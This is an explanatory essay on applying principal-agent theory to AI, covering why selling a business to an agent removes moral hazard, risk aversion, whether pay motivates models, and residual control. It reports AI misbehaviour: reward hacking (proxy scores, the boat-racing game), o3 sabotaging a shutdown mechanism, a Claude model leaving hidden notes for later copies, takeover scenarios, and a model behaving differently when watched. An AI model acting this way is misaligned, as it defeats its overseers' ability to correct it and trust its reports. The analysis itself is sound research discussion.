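# Making an AI agent the residual claimant: how risk, incentives and control move together

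## How selling the firm to the agent solves the incentive problem

The residual claimant of a business keeps whatever income is left after all fixed payments and bears the loss when too little comes in. In an ordinary company, the residual claimants are the shareholders, who get what remains after employees receive wages and lenders receive interest. A well-known argument in economic theory favors giving this position to whoever does the work. If an owner cannot see how well a manager is working, the owner can sell the manager the business for a fixed fee. The manager then keeps everything the business earns beyond the fee, and so has a strong incentive to run it well.

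Firms now give AI systems long, loosely specified tasks and can observe only part of what those systems do. One could imagine the same remedy here, in which the AI pays a fee and keeps the earnings, and nobody has to check its work. Whether that makes sense depends on the original argument's assumptions, most of which economists worked out in the 1970s for human agents.

### The problem of hidden effort

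The argument involves a principal, who wants a task done, and an agent, who does it. Collard-Wexler, Asker and Skreta (2012), in *Lecture notes on Moral Hazard, i.e. the Hidden Action Principle-Agent Model*, give as examples an owner and a manager, an insurer and its customer, a manufacturer and its distributors, and a bank and its borrowers. In each pair, the principal sees the outcome but not everything the agent did. A bad year may mean that the manager was idle, or only that the market fell. The resulting problem, called moral hazard, is that the agent chooses its hidden actions to suit itself, because someone else bears part of the consequences.

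Economists call the hidden action "effort", though Holmström (2016), in *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, warns against taking the word literally. It stands for anything that raises expected output and requires some sacrifice from the agent. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) applies the idea to AI agents, where the hidden choice is which language model to run on a task and how many tokens (the small units of text models process) to use. Using a cheap model and few tokens saves the agent money but gives the principal a worse answer.

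Since the principal cannot pay for effort directly, it pays for output, and the contract has to meet two conditions. The participation constraint requires that the agent expect at least as much from the contract as from its best alternative, or outside option. The incentive constraint requires that, given the pay, the effort the principal wants is also the effort that is best for the agent. If the principal could observe effort and a court could enforce it, the contract could specify effort directly and the incentive constraint would drop away. The parties could then achieve the first-best, which is the outcome that maximises their joint payoff. The loss from moral hazard is the amount by which their actual joint payoff falls short of this.

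A risk-neutral party cares only about the average payoff, so it is indifferent between 50 for certain and a coin toss that pays 100 or nothing. A risk-averse party would accept a sure amount below 50 to avoid the toss.

### The derivation

Write *q* for output, *e* for effort and *c*(*e*) for what the effort costs the agent. Output depends partly on luck, so effort fixes only its expected value, E[*q*]. Whatever the principal pays, the agent receives, so the payment cancels out of the joint payoff, which is simply

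E[*q*] − *c*(*e*).

The first-best effort is the one that makes this as large as possible. Now suppose that the agent pays a fixed fee *k* and keeps all the output, so that its net pay is *w*(*q*) = *q* − *k*. If the agent is risk neutral, it chooses effort to maximise

E[*q*] − *c*(*e*) − *k*.

The two expressions differ only by *k*, which does not depend on effort, so the same effort level maximizes both. The agent therefore picks the first-best effort while maximizing only its own payoff, and the principal never needs to observe that effort.

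Georgiadis shows in *Module 5* of a set of lecture notes on information economics that the principal can raise the fee, *k*, until the participation constraint only just holds. The fee then equals the whole joint payoff at the best effort, less the agent's outside option. Both the principal and the agent end up exactly as well off as if the principal had been able to dictate the effort. Laffont and Martimort (2001), in *The Theory of Incentives I*, have the agent pay before anyone knows the output, and describe the arrangement as selling the agent the property rights over the firm. Rasmusen (2005), in *Further Topics in Moral Hazard*, calls it selling the store and gives the leveraged buyout, in which managers buy their own company largely with borrowed money, as the everyday example.

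A mistake about *k* does little harm to efficiency. The principal gives away money if it asks too little, and the agent walks away if it asks too much, but any agent that accepts will choose the same effort, because the fee is already sunk when it decides how hard to work. For the same reason, the sale can work even when the principal doesn't know what the project will cost the agent. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) states that the sale still leads to the efficient choice when only the agent knows this cost, provided that the agent is risk neutral and has enough wealth to pay.

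For example, a project is worth 100 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. The probability of success equals the agent's effort *e*, a number between 0 and 1, and effort costs the agent 62.5*e*². The agent's outside option is worth nothing. An agent that has bought the project gains 100 for each unit of success probability, while the marginal cost of effort is 125*e*, so it chooses *e* = 0.8. Expected output is then 80 and effort costs 40, which leaves a joint surplus of 40. This is also the highest fee the agent would agree to pay for the project.

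Suppose instead that the agent pays no fee and keeps half the output. It still bears the full cost of effort but gets only 50 from a success, so it raises effort only until the marginal cost, 125*e*, equals 50, at *e* = 0.4. Expected output falls to 40, the cost of effort to 10 and the surplus to 30, which is 10 less than the first-best. The principal collects 20 and the agent nets 10. For any share *s*, effort is 0.8*s* and the surplus falls short of the first-best by 40(1 − *s*)².

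| Agent's share of output | Effort | Expected output | Cost of effort | Joint surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of it (a sale) | 0.80 | 80 | 40 | 40 |
| Nine tenths | 0.72 | 72 | 32.4 | 39.6 |
| Half | 0.40 | 40 | 10 | 30 |
| A quarter | 0.20 | 20 | 2.5 | 17.5 |
| None (a flat wage) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The shortfall grows with the square of the share the agent gives up, so it is only 0.4 of the 40 when the agent keeps nine tenths of the output. The case for a full stake rather than a large one is therefore weaker in practice than the theorem suggests, at least when costs have this shape.

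The first-best can sometimes be reached without selling the firm. Holmström lists three cases in which hidden effort does no harm. In the first, the agent is risk-neutral. In the second, the project has no uncertainty, so output reveals effort exactly. In the third, some outcomes are impossible unless the agent has slacked, so a severe enough penalty for those outcomes keeps it from slacking on an otherwise fixed wage. The last two cases don't fit the example, because an agent working at 0.8 still fails one time in five, so failure doesn't prove that it slacked. Any contract that gets effort up to 0.8 there has to leave the agent 100 better off after a success than after a failure, which makes the contract equivalent to a sale even if the payment is called a bonus.

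### What the 1979 papers proved

Three papers published in 1979 gave the theory much of its modern form. Of these, *Optimal Incentive Contracts with Imperfect Information* (Harris and Raviv, 1979) presents the sale most directly. The proof starts with any contract, even one that bases pay on perfectly observed output, effort and luck. It replaces that contract with one that guarantees the principal the average amount it would have received and leaves the agent the rest. The principal is no worse off, and is better off if it dislikes risk. The agent, being risk neutral, would be just as well off if it behaved as before, and may do better by changing its behaviour. A sale therefore matches or beats every other contract, including those that rely on perfect surveillance.

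Monitoring a risk-neutral agent therefore adds nothing. Harris and Raviv show that when an agent acts before it knows what its luck will be, monitoring can help only if both the agent is risk averse and the principal cannot observe the luck. If the principal can observe both the output and the luck, it can work out the agent's effort without monitoring.

Shavell (1979), in *Risk Sharing and Incentives in the Principal and Agent Relationship*, studies how a fee schedule both allocates risk and creates incentives, and how the best schedule depends on each party's attitude to risk. The paper covers cases where the principal knows only the outcome and cases where it also has imperfect information about what the agent did. Harris and Raviv credit Shavell with proving that imperfect monitoring yields real gains wherever perfect monitoring would.

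Holmström (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, cites an earlier version of Harris and Raviv's work, treats the risk-neutral case as settled, and assumes risk aversion from the start. Under these assumptions, the best available contract is strictly worse than the first-best, and any additional information about the agent's action, however imperfect, can make both parties better off. Economists call the second result the informativeness principle. In its later form, an additional signal has value if and only if it carries information about the agent's action that output does not. Holmström also criticises Harris and Raviv's monitors, which catch any shirking with some positive probability, because real supervision is seldom that good. Such monitors bring the principal almost as close to the first-best as observing effort directly would.

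### Why a risk-averse agent breaks the result

A sale moves all the risk to the buyer. In the example, the agent pays 40 for the project and puts in effort that costs it another 40. It then has an 80 per cent chance of coming out 20 ahead and a 20 per cent chance of ending up 80 behind. The average is zero, which a risk-neutral agent with no better option will accept but a risk-averse agent will not. Suppose a risk-averse agent values an 80 per cent chance of 100 the same as a certain 70. If it is to work at 0.8, it will pay at most 30 for the project, so 10 of the surplus is lost. This is pure waste, because a risk-neutral principal could have carried the same risk at no cost.

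So the principal would like to insure the agent with a flat wage and also to motivate it with the whole output, and it cannot do both. Georgiadis, in *Module 4*, of the same lecture notes, derives the compromise for contracts that consist of a salary plus a fixed share of output. The best share is

1 / (1 + *rc*σ²),

where *r* measures the agent's aversion to risk, *c* how steeply the cost of effort rises, and σ² how much luck affects output. With *r* = 0 the share is 1, and the contract is a sale. When *rc*σ² equals 1 the share is one half, and effort is half its first-best level. Holmström's 1979 paper has a more particular illustration, a repairman whose effort determines how long a machine can be expected to run. With risk aversion and no monitoring, effort falls from 1 to ½, and the weighted sum of the two parties' payoffs falls from ¾ to 9⁄16.

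Rasmusen takes an older example from the legal writer Oliver Wendell Holmes. Sailors once received no wages if their ship was wrecked, and Holmes guessed that the rule was there to keep them from taking to the lifeboats too soon. The rule gave them a stake in the ship by making the people on board who could least afford the loss bear the risk of a storm.

In *The Tenuous Trade-Off between Risk and Incentives*, Prendergast reports that empirical tests of this trade-off had met with little success, and that the data suggested stronger incentives in more uncertain settings, the opposite of what the formula predicts. These findings are a reason not to read the formula as a description of how firms actually pay, but they don't affect the argument for selling the firm to the agent, which concerns agents that do not mind risk.

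(The sale can also fail because the buyer cannot pay. In the example the agent must be able to lose 40, and limited liability, a floor on what an agent can lose, may rule that out even when it does not mind the risk.)

### What "first-best" counts and what it omits

In agency theory, an outcome is "first-best" when the sum of the two parties' payoffs, each measured by that party's own preferences, is as large as it can be. An outcome can meet this definition without being the best one overall.

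The agent's preferences account for half of this sum, since 40 of the 80 in expected output goes to offset the agent's cost of effort in the example. For a human worker that cost is fatigue, or time away from other things, and few people would object to counting it. For an AI it could be a bill for computing power, which is a real use of resources and should also be counted. But it could instead be an aversion that the system happened to acquire in training, and then it is less clear why reducing it should count as a gain. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (2026) sets out several ways of understanding AI preferences, and on the most literal of them the preferences are whatever training has reinforced. Agency theory takes preferences as given, but here a developer has produced them, perhaps by accident. Whether they deserve any weight depends partly on the moral status of AI systems,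 which *Post-AGI Economies* (2026), a paper on welfare economics, treats as an open question.

Suppose that the agent in the example also has a side project, which the principal regards as worthless and which lowers the chance of success by 0.2. An agent that owns all the output loses 20 by pursuing it, while an agent with a half share loses only 10. If the side project is worth 15 to the agent, the half-sharer will pursue it and the owner will not, so in this case the sale works as its defenders promise. But if the side project is worth 30 to the agent, the owner will pursue it too. Expected output is then 60, effort costs 40 and the side project adds 30, so the joint surplus rises from 40 to 50. This is an improvement by the definition of first-best, and the agent would pay a higher fee for the chance to pursue the project.

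Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, presents a model with a similar structure. Human-owned firms give computing capacity to an AI agent that values both the firm's expected profit and a "proxy score" from an unauthorised task, such as passing an evaluation without solving the underlying problem. The agent gives the firm's profit its full weight, much as a residual claimant would, but still diverts capacity whenever the first unit diverted adds more to its score than it takes from expected profit. It keeps diverting until the marginal gain equals the marginal loss. An agent that values the proxy score little enough may therefore divert nothing, so a misaligned objective does not always show in behaviour. Pinter judges outcomes by human consumption and excludes the proxy score. This choice is defensible, but it differs from agency theory's joint surplus,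 which would count the agent's enjoyment of its score as a benefit.

Third parties are missing from the sum altogether. If the side project did 45 worth of damage to outsiders, nothing in the contract would change, because neither the buyer nor the seller pays for it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield trace the general claim that voluntary trade leads to efficient results back to a theorem which requires, among other things, that people can trade in every effect, including effects on third parties. They add that some things people value, such as rights to fair treatment, cannot be fully traded at all. In Pinter's model the damage also feeds on itself. Diversion across the economy raises the probability of a common loss, which cuts the profits of every firm and leaves the proxy scores untouched, so honest work becomes less attractive to each agent in turn. With one set of parameter values the model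 has three equilibria, in which agents divert about 3, 35 or 87 per cent of capacity. (Pinter also asked leading AI models for plausible values. Their central estimates gave a single equilibrium with relatively little diversion.)

After the sale, the principal holds only a fixed fee. The textbook account treats this as an advantage because the fee protects the principal from both bad luck and the agent's idleness. It also means that the principal's income doesn't depend on how the project goes. A principal that asked for 40 gets 40 whether or not the agent pursues its side project, so it can't infer from the payment what the agent is doing. If it had kept half the output, it would have had 10 at stake and some reason to check. An ordinary sale usually also transfers the right to decide how the business is run, though the formal model requires only the transfer of income.

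An owner who knows the buyer's motives need not worry about any of this. In his lecture, Holmström explicitly assumes that the principal and the agent know each other's utility functions, so the principal can forecast behaviour it cannot see. In the 1979 models, the principal is unsure only of how hard the agent works, and apart from attitudes to risk, their interests conflict only because the agent dislikes work. For AI, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a designer who sets the system's goal and in principle shares it, but the reward function used to train the system routinely fails to capture what people want. Their example is a system that OpenAI trained on points in a boat-racing video game, which circled to collect points and never finished the race.

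Harris and Raviv proved that monitoring a risk-neutral agent's effort has no value once the agent owns the output. Their proof covers information about an action whose disutility to the agent is already known, but not information about what the agent is trying to achieve. With an AI whose aims are uncertain, a principal would most want to know those aims before agreeing to a fixed fee, so the theorem does not carry over as it stands.

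## Whether a stake in the outcome motivates an AI

The case for selling the firm to the agent depends on an unstated assumption that receiving 100 when the project succeeds makes the agent 100 better off. This is safe to assume of a human manager but not of an AI, because an agent with no use for money has no more reason to work after buying the business than before.

### What could serve as payment

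Paying or rewarding an AI can mean giving it a score during training, promising it a sum in its instructions, or giving it property that it keeps and can spend, and these work in quite different ways.

In reinforcement learning, a program scores a model's attempts at a task and adjusts the model's parameters so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. The model cannot save the score or exchange it for anything, and the scores usually stop once training ends. Training a model on profit therefore changes what it tends to do without giving it a stake in the profit. In contract theory's terms, training changes the agent's preferences, not its pay. If this worked perfectly, the owner could keep the whole output and still get first-best effort. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, a survey for economists, Hadfield and Koh (2025) similarly note that most people dislike work, but that designers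 can ostensibly give an AI a reward function that prevents shirking, so that nobody needs to monitor it or enforce a contract.

It costs even less to write in the agent's instructions that a bonus depends on the result, since no money has to exist. A model trained on many examples of people working harder for a bonus may imitate them, but that would be an effect of the wording. Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, gives a formal test of this. If two situations leave an agent with the same available actions and the same payoffs, its best action is the same in both. An empty promise can therefore only work by changing what the agent believes, and Su expects any effect to disappear when the agent's context resets, unless its memory preserves the promise.

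Property is the closest match to a residual claim. An AI with its own account could buy computing time, hire other agents or give the money away. Hadfield and Koh describe legal personhood as one possible way to make AIs accountable. An AI would hold assets in its own name, and a court could seize them. They stress that this would need new legal regimes. Su proposes something more limited, a ledger of credits that an agent earns for verified results and can spend on future computation. The principal sets the terms and can reset the agent at any time.

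### What effort costs, and who pays it

An AI doesn't get tired, but its work uses computing power and tokens, and it may also take capacity away from the system's other goals. These two effects have different consequences for a sale.

A stake in the output gives an AI the right incentive only if the AI also pays for its own computing, but normally the deployer pays. Take the earlier project, where effort *e* costs 62.5*e*², and suppose that the AI wants money and holds a share of the output while the deployer pays for the computing. Because the AI bears none of the cost, even a 1 per cent share is enough to push its effort to the maximum of 1. Expected output is then 100 and the computing bill is 62.5, so the surplus is 37.5, which is less than the 40 available at the efficient effort of 0.8. The AI spends too much on computing, whereas the usual textbook problem is an agent who works too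 little.

Now suppose the AI must give up progress on its other goals to work, and let *m* be the value it puts on one unit of money relative to what it gives up. After a sale it chooses *e* = 0.8*m*, and the highest fee it will accept is 40*m*. The original example is the case *m* = 1. An AI that values money half as much works at 0.4 and pays at most 20. One that doesn't value money pays nothing, and the stake doesn't motivate it to work. When *m* is low, the sale is worth much less, but the theorem still holds in the sense that the buyer does what is best by its own preferences and the principal's.

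If the AI's only cost is a computing bill that it pays from its own account, *m* multiplies both the gain and the cost, so it cancels out. Any AI with some use for money would then choose 0.8, provided nothing else affects the choice. But when *m* is very small, even a slight habit left over from training would outweigh the stake.

Whether a stake motivates an AI also depends on what "the AI" refers to. If it is the company that deploys the system, ordinary contract theory applies, because a company can own and lose money. The model itself is a set of parameters that may be running in thousands of places at once, so it is hard to see who would receive a payment to it. A single running copy may stop existing when its task ends, so a later payment can motivate it only if it cares about something beyond its own run.

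Unlike any of these, Su's agent is a lasting identity made up of an account, a memory, a set of permissions and a track record. The principal can swap the model underneath, and Su's system chooses a smaller or larger model for each task. The bonus belongs to something like a job, which different models hold from one task to the next, and it is far from obvious that any of them has a reason to care about the job's future income.

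### Experiments on how models respond

*Of Models and Tin Men* (Phelps and Ranson, 2023) reports 960 trials with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both long superseded. The model played a shopping assistant with two principals. The researchers prompted it to act in the customer's best interests and also to represent a company, whose values the prompt described. In one scenario the company was Shell, and the customer had $50,000 to spend and preferred an electric car. The shop offered a Tesla for $40,000 and a Porsche Cayenne for $50,000. Phelps and Ranson varied who would see the model's explanation of its choice: the customer, the company, both or neither.

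When Shell would not see the explanation, GPT-3.5 bought the Tesla almost every time. When Shell would see it, GPT-3.5 bought the Porsche in 62 to 77 per cent of trials, depending on the settings. GPT-4 nearly always bought the Porsche, whoever was reading. (In a control scenario the customer preferred a Nazi propaganda film to a romantic comedy, and both models always rented the comedy.)

A line of text about the audience changed GPT-3.5's choices, rather as an employee acts differently when the boss is watching. But Shell could not reward or punish the model, so the result doesn't show that rewards or punishments would motivate it. Phelps and Ranson suggest that bonuses might work on language models as they do on salespeople, but leave testing this to later work.

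Su's November 2026 paper comes closer to that test, though most of its numbers come from a simulator. The simulated agent is a formula that picks the effort level with the highest payoff. Because that payoff includes a bonus, the agent is built to respond to pay. Su measures the response with an "incentive elasticity", the percentage change in the principal's return on investment for each 1 per cent change in a setting such as the bonus or the agent's permissions. Return on investment here is the value of successful work divided by the cost of resources used.

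Pay had little effect, even in the simulator. Raising the bonus rate by half increased the return by 1.7 per cent, an elasticity of 0.04 that is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Cutting the agent's authority from an average level of 3.6 to 1, on a scale from 0 to 4, reduced the return by 75 per cent. Su attributes the weak effect of pay to the agent already working hard, which left little room for improvement. That may be right, but the measure tracks the principal's return and not the agent's effort, so anything that makes the agent more useful counts as an incentive. A forklift restricted to one warehouse aisle would also show a high elasticity with respect to permissions, even though a forklift has no motivation.

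In the simulator, when the principal paid bonuses based on the agent's own reports, verified success stayed at about 55 per cent, but the principal's net gain of 5,269 became a loss of 3,166. A sale avoids this particular failure because the buyer's income is what the business actually earns.

### Whether an AI needs a lasting identity

Su's main theoretical result concerns an agent that meets the same principal again and again. The principal pays a bonus for each verified success and withdraws it forever after a verified failure. Write *u*ᴴ and *u*ᴸ for what the agent nets per period from high and low effort, and δ for the weight it puts on the next period relative to this one. When low effort pays better in the short run, Su's theorem states that the agent will work hard if and only if

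δ ≥ (*u*ᴸ − *u*ᴴ) / *u*ᴸ.

In the running example, suppose the agent can choose an effort of 0.8, which costs it 40, or 0.4, which costs it 10. With a bonus of 60 per success and perfect verification, high effort nets 8 and low effort nets 14. The threshold for δ is 6/14, or about 0.43. An agent that starts afresh each time has a δ of zero, so it chooses low effort. Su concludes that designers can get more effort by giving an agent memory, tenure and future rewards it could lose.

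The proof seems to contain a mistake. It assumes that low effort always triggers the punishment, but under the contract only failure does. An agent with effort 0.8 still fails one time in five, and one with effort 0.4 avoids punishment two times in five. If *V* is the value of always working hard, then *V* = 8/(1 − 0.8δ), and the agent will keep working hard as long as *V* ≥ 14 + 0.4δ*V*. This requires δ to be at least 0.75, so the agent has to care about the future a good deal more than the theorem implies.

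Su also writes that when verification is imperfect or effort is costly, an agent without a future cannot sustain high effort "no matter how large the bonus". The formula doesn't support this. Within a single period, the two effort levels net the same at a bonus of 75, and at 100, which is the full stake, high effort nets 40 and low effort nets 30. A large stake can therefore substitute for a lasting identity. But the bonus arrives after the work, so a copy that is about to stop running must still care whether it arrives.

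The simulation provides little evidence for or against the theorem. Removing tenure from the full system changed the return by 0.1 per cent. Su attributes this to a bonus that was already large enough. That explanation is consistent with the formula, but it leaves the effect of lasting identity untested.

### A test with real models, and the evidence on risk

Su also ran 240 trials with two real models on 60 checkable office tasks, such as finding a common slot in several calendars. Half the trials used a neutral prompt, and the other half used a prompt that also told the agent its bonus and continued employment depended on demonstrating success. With a small model and a fixed budget, the neutral prompt produced 54 correct answers out of 60 and the bonus prompt produced 52, a difference that could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.62). The model used about 7 per cent more tokens under the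 bonus prompt.

When Su instead sent the more valuable tasks to a larger model with a bigger token budget, checked every answer and allowed one retry, success did rise, reaching 100 per cent in both conditions. Su presents this as allocation working where words fail. The result is good evidence that larger models with a second chance do better, but not about motivation, since success could have risen without either model being motivated.

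The null result for the bonus prompt is weak evidence too. The small model solved most of the tasks under either prompt, so extra effort had little room to improve the results, and the confidence intervals are wide enough to include a moderate effect. Most importantly, the model never received a bonus. As Su writes, "We cannot pay a language model". A better test would give a model an account that lasts across tasks, let it spend the balance on things unrelated to the work, and vary its share of the output on tasks where more effort visibly helps. It would also be informative to find that the model spent the money on nothing in particular.

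A buyer of the firm must also be willing to bear risk. Hadfield and Koh cite experiments, including work by Mazeika and colleagues, in which language models made decisions about risk and time consistently enough to look like maximisers of expected utility. This consistency doesn't show that the models are risk-neutral, because a risk-averse agent can also choose consistently. Hadfield and Koh also cite Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, who challenge the idea that language models have stable preferences, and they judge the evidence on AI behaviour insufficient even for the models of 2025. An earlier draft of Hadfield and Koh's paper adds that the top model of 2024 scored only 33 per cent better than guessing on tests of economic reasoning. Models have improved a great deal since, and the tests measured skill at the calculations, not willingness to bear risk.

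If the buyer is a pool of copies, its attitude to risk may matter less. One copy taking on the project faces a standard deviation of 40 around its expected output of 80. A hundred copies that share the proceeds of a hundred independent projects face a standard deviation of only 4 each, so even a fairly risk-averse pool could afford to pay nearly the full fee. But the projects may not be independent, because Hadfield and Koh warn that copies of the same system are likely to make the same mistakes. If all hundred fail together, pooling removes none of the risk.

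### Shops run by AI agents

AI agents have run several small businesses in trials that resemble tests of ownership. In the first phase of Project Vend, Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs put a version of Claude, named Claudius, in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Willison's *Project Vend* quotes the system prompt, which began "You are the owner of a vending machine" and told the model to generate profits and that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Claudius lost money, and employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes well below cost.

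Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models and better tools, in which loss-making weeks largely disappeared. Anthropic also added an AI chief executive, Seymour Cash, to press Claudius with sales targets. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent and giveaways by half. But Cash approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them, tripled refunds and doubled store credits. Anthropic concludes that the shop may have made money in spite of its chief executive. It gives more credit to procedures, such as making Claudius check prices and delivery times before quoting them, and to tools that showed what each item had cost.

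Claudius was not lazy, but it made errors, and Anthropic suspects that many of them came from its training to be helpful. That training may have led it to run the shop like a friend who wants to be nice. If so, its real objective differed from the one in its prompt, and calling it the owner did not change that. It is unknown whether a real share of the profits would have helped, because Claudius had no claim to the money it managed. Vending-Bench, Andon Labs' simulated version of the business, doesn't settle the question either, because its money isn't real.

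In April 2026 Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a San Francisco shop run by an AI agent named Luna. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that the owners gave Luna $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of turning a profit. Luna handles hiring, stock, prices and suppliers, according to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026). In the first two weeks, Luna hired staff, muddled their schedules and placed large unnecessary orders. Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. Fortune (2026) reported that by June Andon Labs was running shops and cafés this way, with a lead agent managing several sub-agents and people hired for the physical work.

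The founders signed the shop's lease, as Good Morning America's *This San Francisco shop is run completely by an AI agent* reports, and the shop's human owners supplied the $100,000. If Luna orders too many candles, the humans pay for them. In the theory's terms, Luna is a manager on a flat wage of zero, even though the shop's website, Andon Market, calls the shop San Francisco's first "AI-owned" boutique and attributes a quotation to "Luna, Owner". These trials are useful evidence of how well current systems can run a shop, but they provide almost no evidence of how a stake would affect those systems.

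### Two views of what goes wrong

If Anthropic is right about Claudius, incentive pay would have been the wrong remedy. A bonus works by making the principal's preferred action serve the agent's own ends, so it can't help when a designer has specified those ends badly. Prize money would not have stopped the boat in OpenAI's racing game from circling for points. Hadfield and Koh describe a model that, after developers fine-tuned it to write insecure code, also suggested that a user with marital troubles hire an assassin. Payment seems unlikely to have prevented this either.

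Su is much more hopeful about incentives. The proposed system limits how far an agent can game its performance review, but Su concedes that if the principal measures the wrong thing, an agent that responds to incentives will pursue the wrong thing more effectively.

Other economists assume the agent has goals of its own. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, the economist Robin Hanson responds to the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who had described a future where automated systems slip out of human control and an automated corporation might "just take the money and run". Hanson objects that this doesn't fit what economists know about agency failures. An agent can earn "agency rents", income beyond what it takes to hire the agent, when the principal and rival agents can't see everything it knows and does. On this view, a badly behaved AI is an agent collecting rents, a kind of agent economists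 have studied for decades.

AIs don't draw wages, but this is no great obstacle to the analysis, since computing time could replace money for any system that has a use for it. The size of the rents is harder to predict. Complex tasks and poor monitoring tend to raise them, but AIs are easy to copy, which gives the principal many rival bidders and should lower the rents.

Hanson's argument is a good reason to doubt that AIs will extract enormous rents simply because they are AIs. It is less reassuring about Christiano's scenario, because rents measure what an agent gains from the job, not what it does with the money. A bodyguard could earn an ordinary salary and use it to buy a gun and kill his employer. Standard models also assume that the principal knows every action the agent could take, even if it can't see which one the agent chooses. Someone who hires a system more capable than themselves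 may not know all the actions open to it.

Hadfield and Koh take a position between the two. They write that AI systems resemble the agents in economic models because they are optimisers, but that nobody can be sure what they are optimising. They therefore resist the idea that economists can relabel the humans in an existing model as AIs. They also report behaviour that looks like AIs pursuing ends of their own. In tests, OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a mechanism for shutting it down, and a Claude model that expected to lose its memory tried to leave hidden notes for later copies of itself. If such behaviour reflects a stable preference for continuing to operate, a principal could offer continued operation as a reward. But the behaviour might only be a product of the test scenario, in which case the offer would not motivate the AI.

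Both views can be right about different systems, which differ in practice in whether their behaviour changes with the payoff. An AI with its own side project will drop it once a stake means it would lose too much by continuing, while an AI that has misunderstood the job will carry on however much it loses.

### The use an AI would have for the money

If a stake in the outcome does motivate an AI, then that AI wants money, presumably to use for something. Offers to pay AIs for cooperating with their developers make the same assumption.

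In the running example, if effort only sets back the AI's other goals and the principal charges the highest fee the AI will accept, the AI takes in 80 on average, pays a fee of 40 and has 40 left. Economists would say that it earns no rent, because the 40 only makes up for the goals it set aside. But setting them aside required no spending, so the AI still has the money. The principal has taken the entire surplus and has also financed an agent whose purposes it may not know. If the effort had consisted only of a computing bill, the 40 would have gone to the supplier, and the AI would have broken even on average.

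One way to avoid this problem would be to build an AI that wants money only to spend it on the principal's purposes. Such an AI doesn't need a stake, since it would work just as hard if the principal kept the money. Another would be to make the AI want points for their own sake. Points cost nothing and can't buy anything, but an agent that wants a higher number would be as willing to alter the ledger as to do the work.

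Su's credits are a more promising compromise, since a principal can limit what they buy. If they buy only computing time for assigned tasks, they will motivate only an AI that already wants to do more of those tasks, and such an AI poses little incentive problem. To motivate any other AI, the credits have to buy something that the AI wants but its principal does not.

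## Why a claim to profits needs the power to decide

Suppose an AI works harder when it keeps what the business earns. A cautious owner might then offer it the profits but let humans make every decision. The textbook formula allows this, because it transfers only income. Yet people who buy a business normally get the right to run it as well as the income. Since the 1980s, economists have had a theory that explains why, and it bears directly on whether the owner's offer would work.

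### Two rights that usually go together

In 1983, Eugene Fama and Michael Jensen used the term residual claimants for those who contract for the rights to an organisation's net cash flow, the income left after fixed payments. A residual claim in this sense gives its holder a right to that money and the risk that comes with it, but no right to make decisions.

*The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (Grossman and Hart, 1986) equates ownership with residual control, the right to control every aspect of an asset that the owner has not explicitly given away by contract. In the paper's example, a publisher orders a fixed number of copies from a printer, then learns that a second print run would be profitable. If the contract has no provision for a second run, whoever owns the press decides whether to print it.

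Hart and Moore (1990), in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, reduce ownership of an asset to a single power, the power to exclude other people from it. This gives the owner some hold over people too, since a worker who needs a machine has a reason to please whoever can lock it away. Hart and Moore also separate control of an asset from the entitlement to its profits. They write that the two often go together but don't have to. A firm that wants part of another firm's verifiable profits can get it by contract, and needs to buy the other firm only if it wants control of the assets.

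| | Residual claim | Power to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Owner-manager of a shop | All of it | Residual control |
| Passive shareholder | A small part | A vote that seldom settles anything |
| Salaried manager | None | Wide, but on loan from the owners |
| Wage worker | None | Some choice in how to do an assigned task |

The salaried manager may set prices and hire staff, but the shareholders as a group hold the residual control. They delegate it to a board, which can overrule or dismiss her. Luna, the AI agent that runs Andon Market, is in the same position as the manager. The cautious owner's offer would instead put an AI in the position of a passive shareholder, except that the AI would also do the work.

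### The argument in four premises

The case against that offer runs as follows.

1. A claim on the result changes what an agent does only if the agent can affect the result.
2. A contract cannot list every decision that will affect the result.
3. Whoever holds the unlisted decisions can use them to take part of the gains once the work is done.
4. An agent that foresees this will work less.

So an agent that owns all the profit on paper, but none of the unlisted decisions, will put in less than the first-best effort.

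Premise 1 is hard to dispute, but it requires very little. A salesman on commission affects his sales without owning anything, and an AI with a few permissions can affect a project's success without running the company. In Su's simulation, cutting the agent's authority did far more harm than a bigger bonus did good. That result fits the premise, but it shows only that an agent needs some discretion, not that it needs ownership.

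The argument depends on the other three, which Hart (2017) illustrates in his Nobel lecture, *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, with a power plant that locates next to a coal mine. The two sign a long-term contract for the quantity, quality and price of coal. Ten years later, ash content turns out to matter. High-ash coal is cheaper to mine but more expensive to burn, and the contract doesn't forbid it. The mine can therefore demand a high price for switching to cleaner coal, and the plant has no good alternative because it has settled next to this mine. Economists call this hold-up. A plant that expects it may build halfway between several mines, and pay more for transport, to avoid depending on any one of them.

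The plant could instead buy the mine and order the manager to dig cleaner coal. But if the manager then thinks of a better way to run the mine, she needs her boss's permission to try it, and he can use his veto to claim some of the gain. So she has less reason to look for improvements than she had as an owner. An AI that works for profits inside a business that people control is in much the same position.

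### Hold-up in the running example

Suppose the AI buys the project from the running example, which pays 100 if it succeeds, but the human seller keeps an asset the AI needs at the end, such as the account through which it must deliver the finished work. *Delegation Rights* (2026) applies the theory of residual control to this kind of asset, the ability to act through somebody's account. It compares investment incentives when the platform controls the asset, when the user does, and under a system of certified delegation.

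After a success, the human refuses to open the account unless the AI hands over half of the 100. The AI has already put in the effort, so it agrees, because 50 is better than nothing. An AI that foresees this works only as hard as one with a half share. Its effort is 0.4 and the surplus is 30 instead of 40, even though the contract gave it the full 100.

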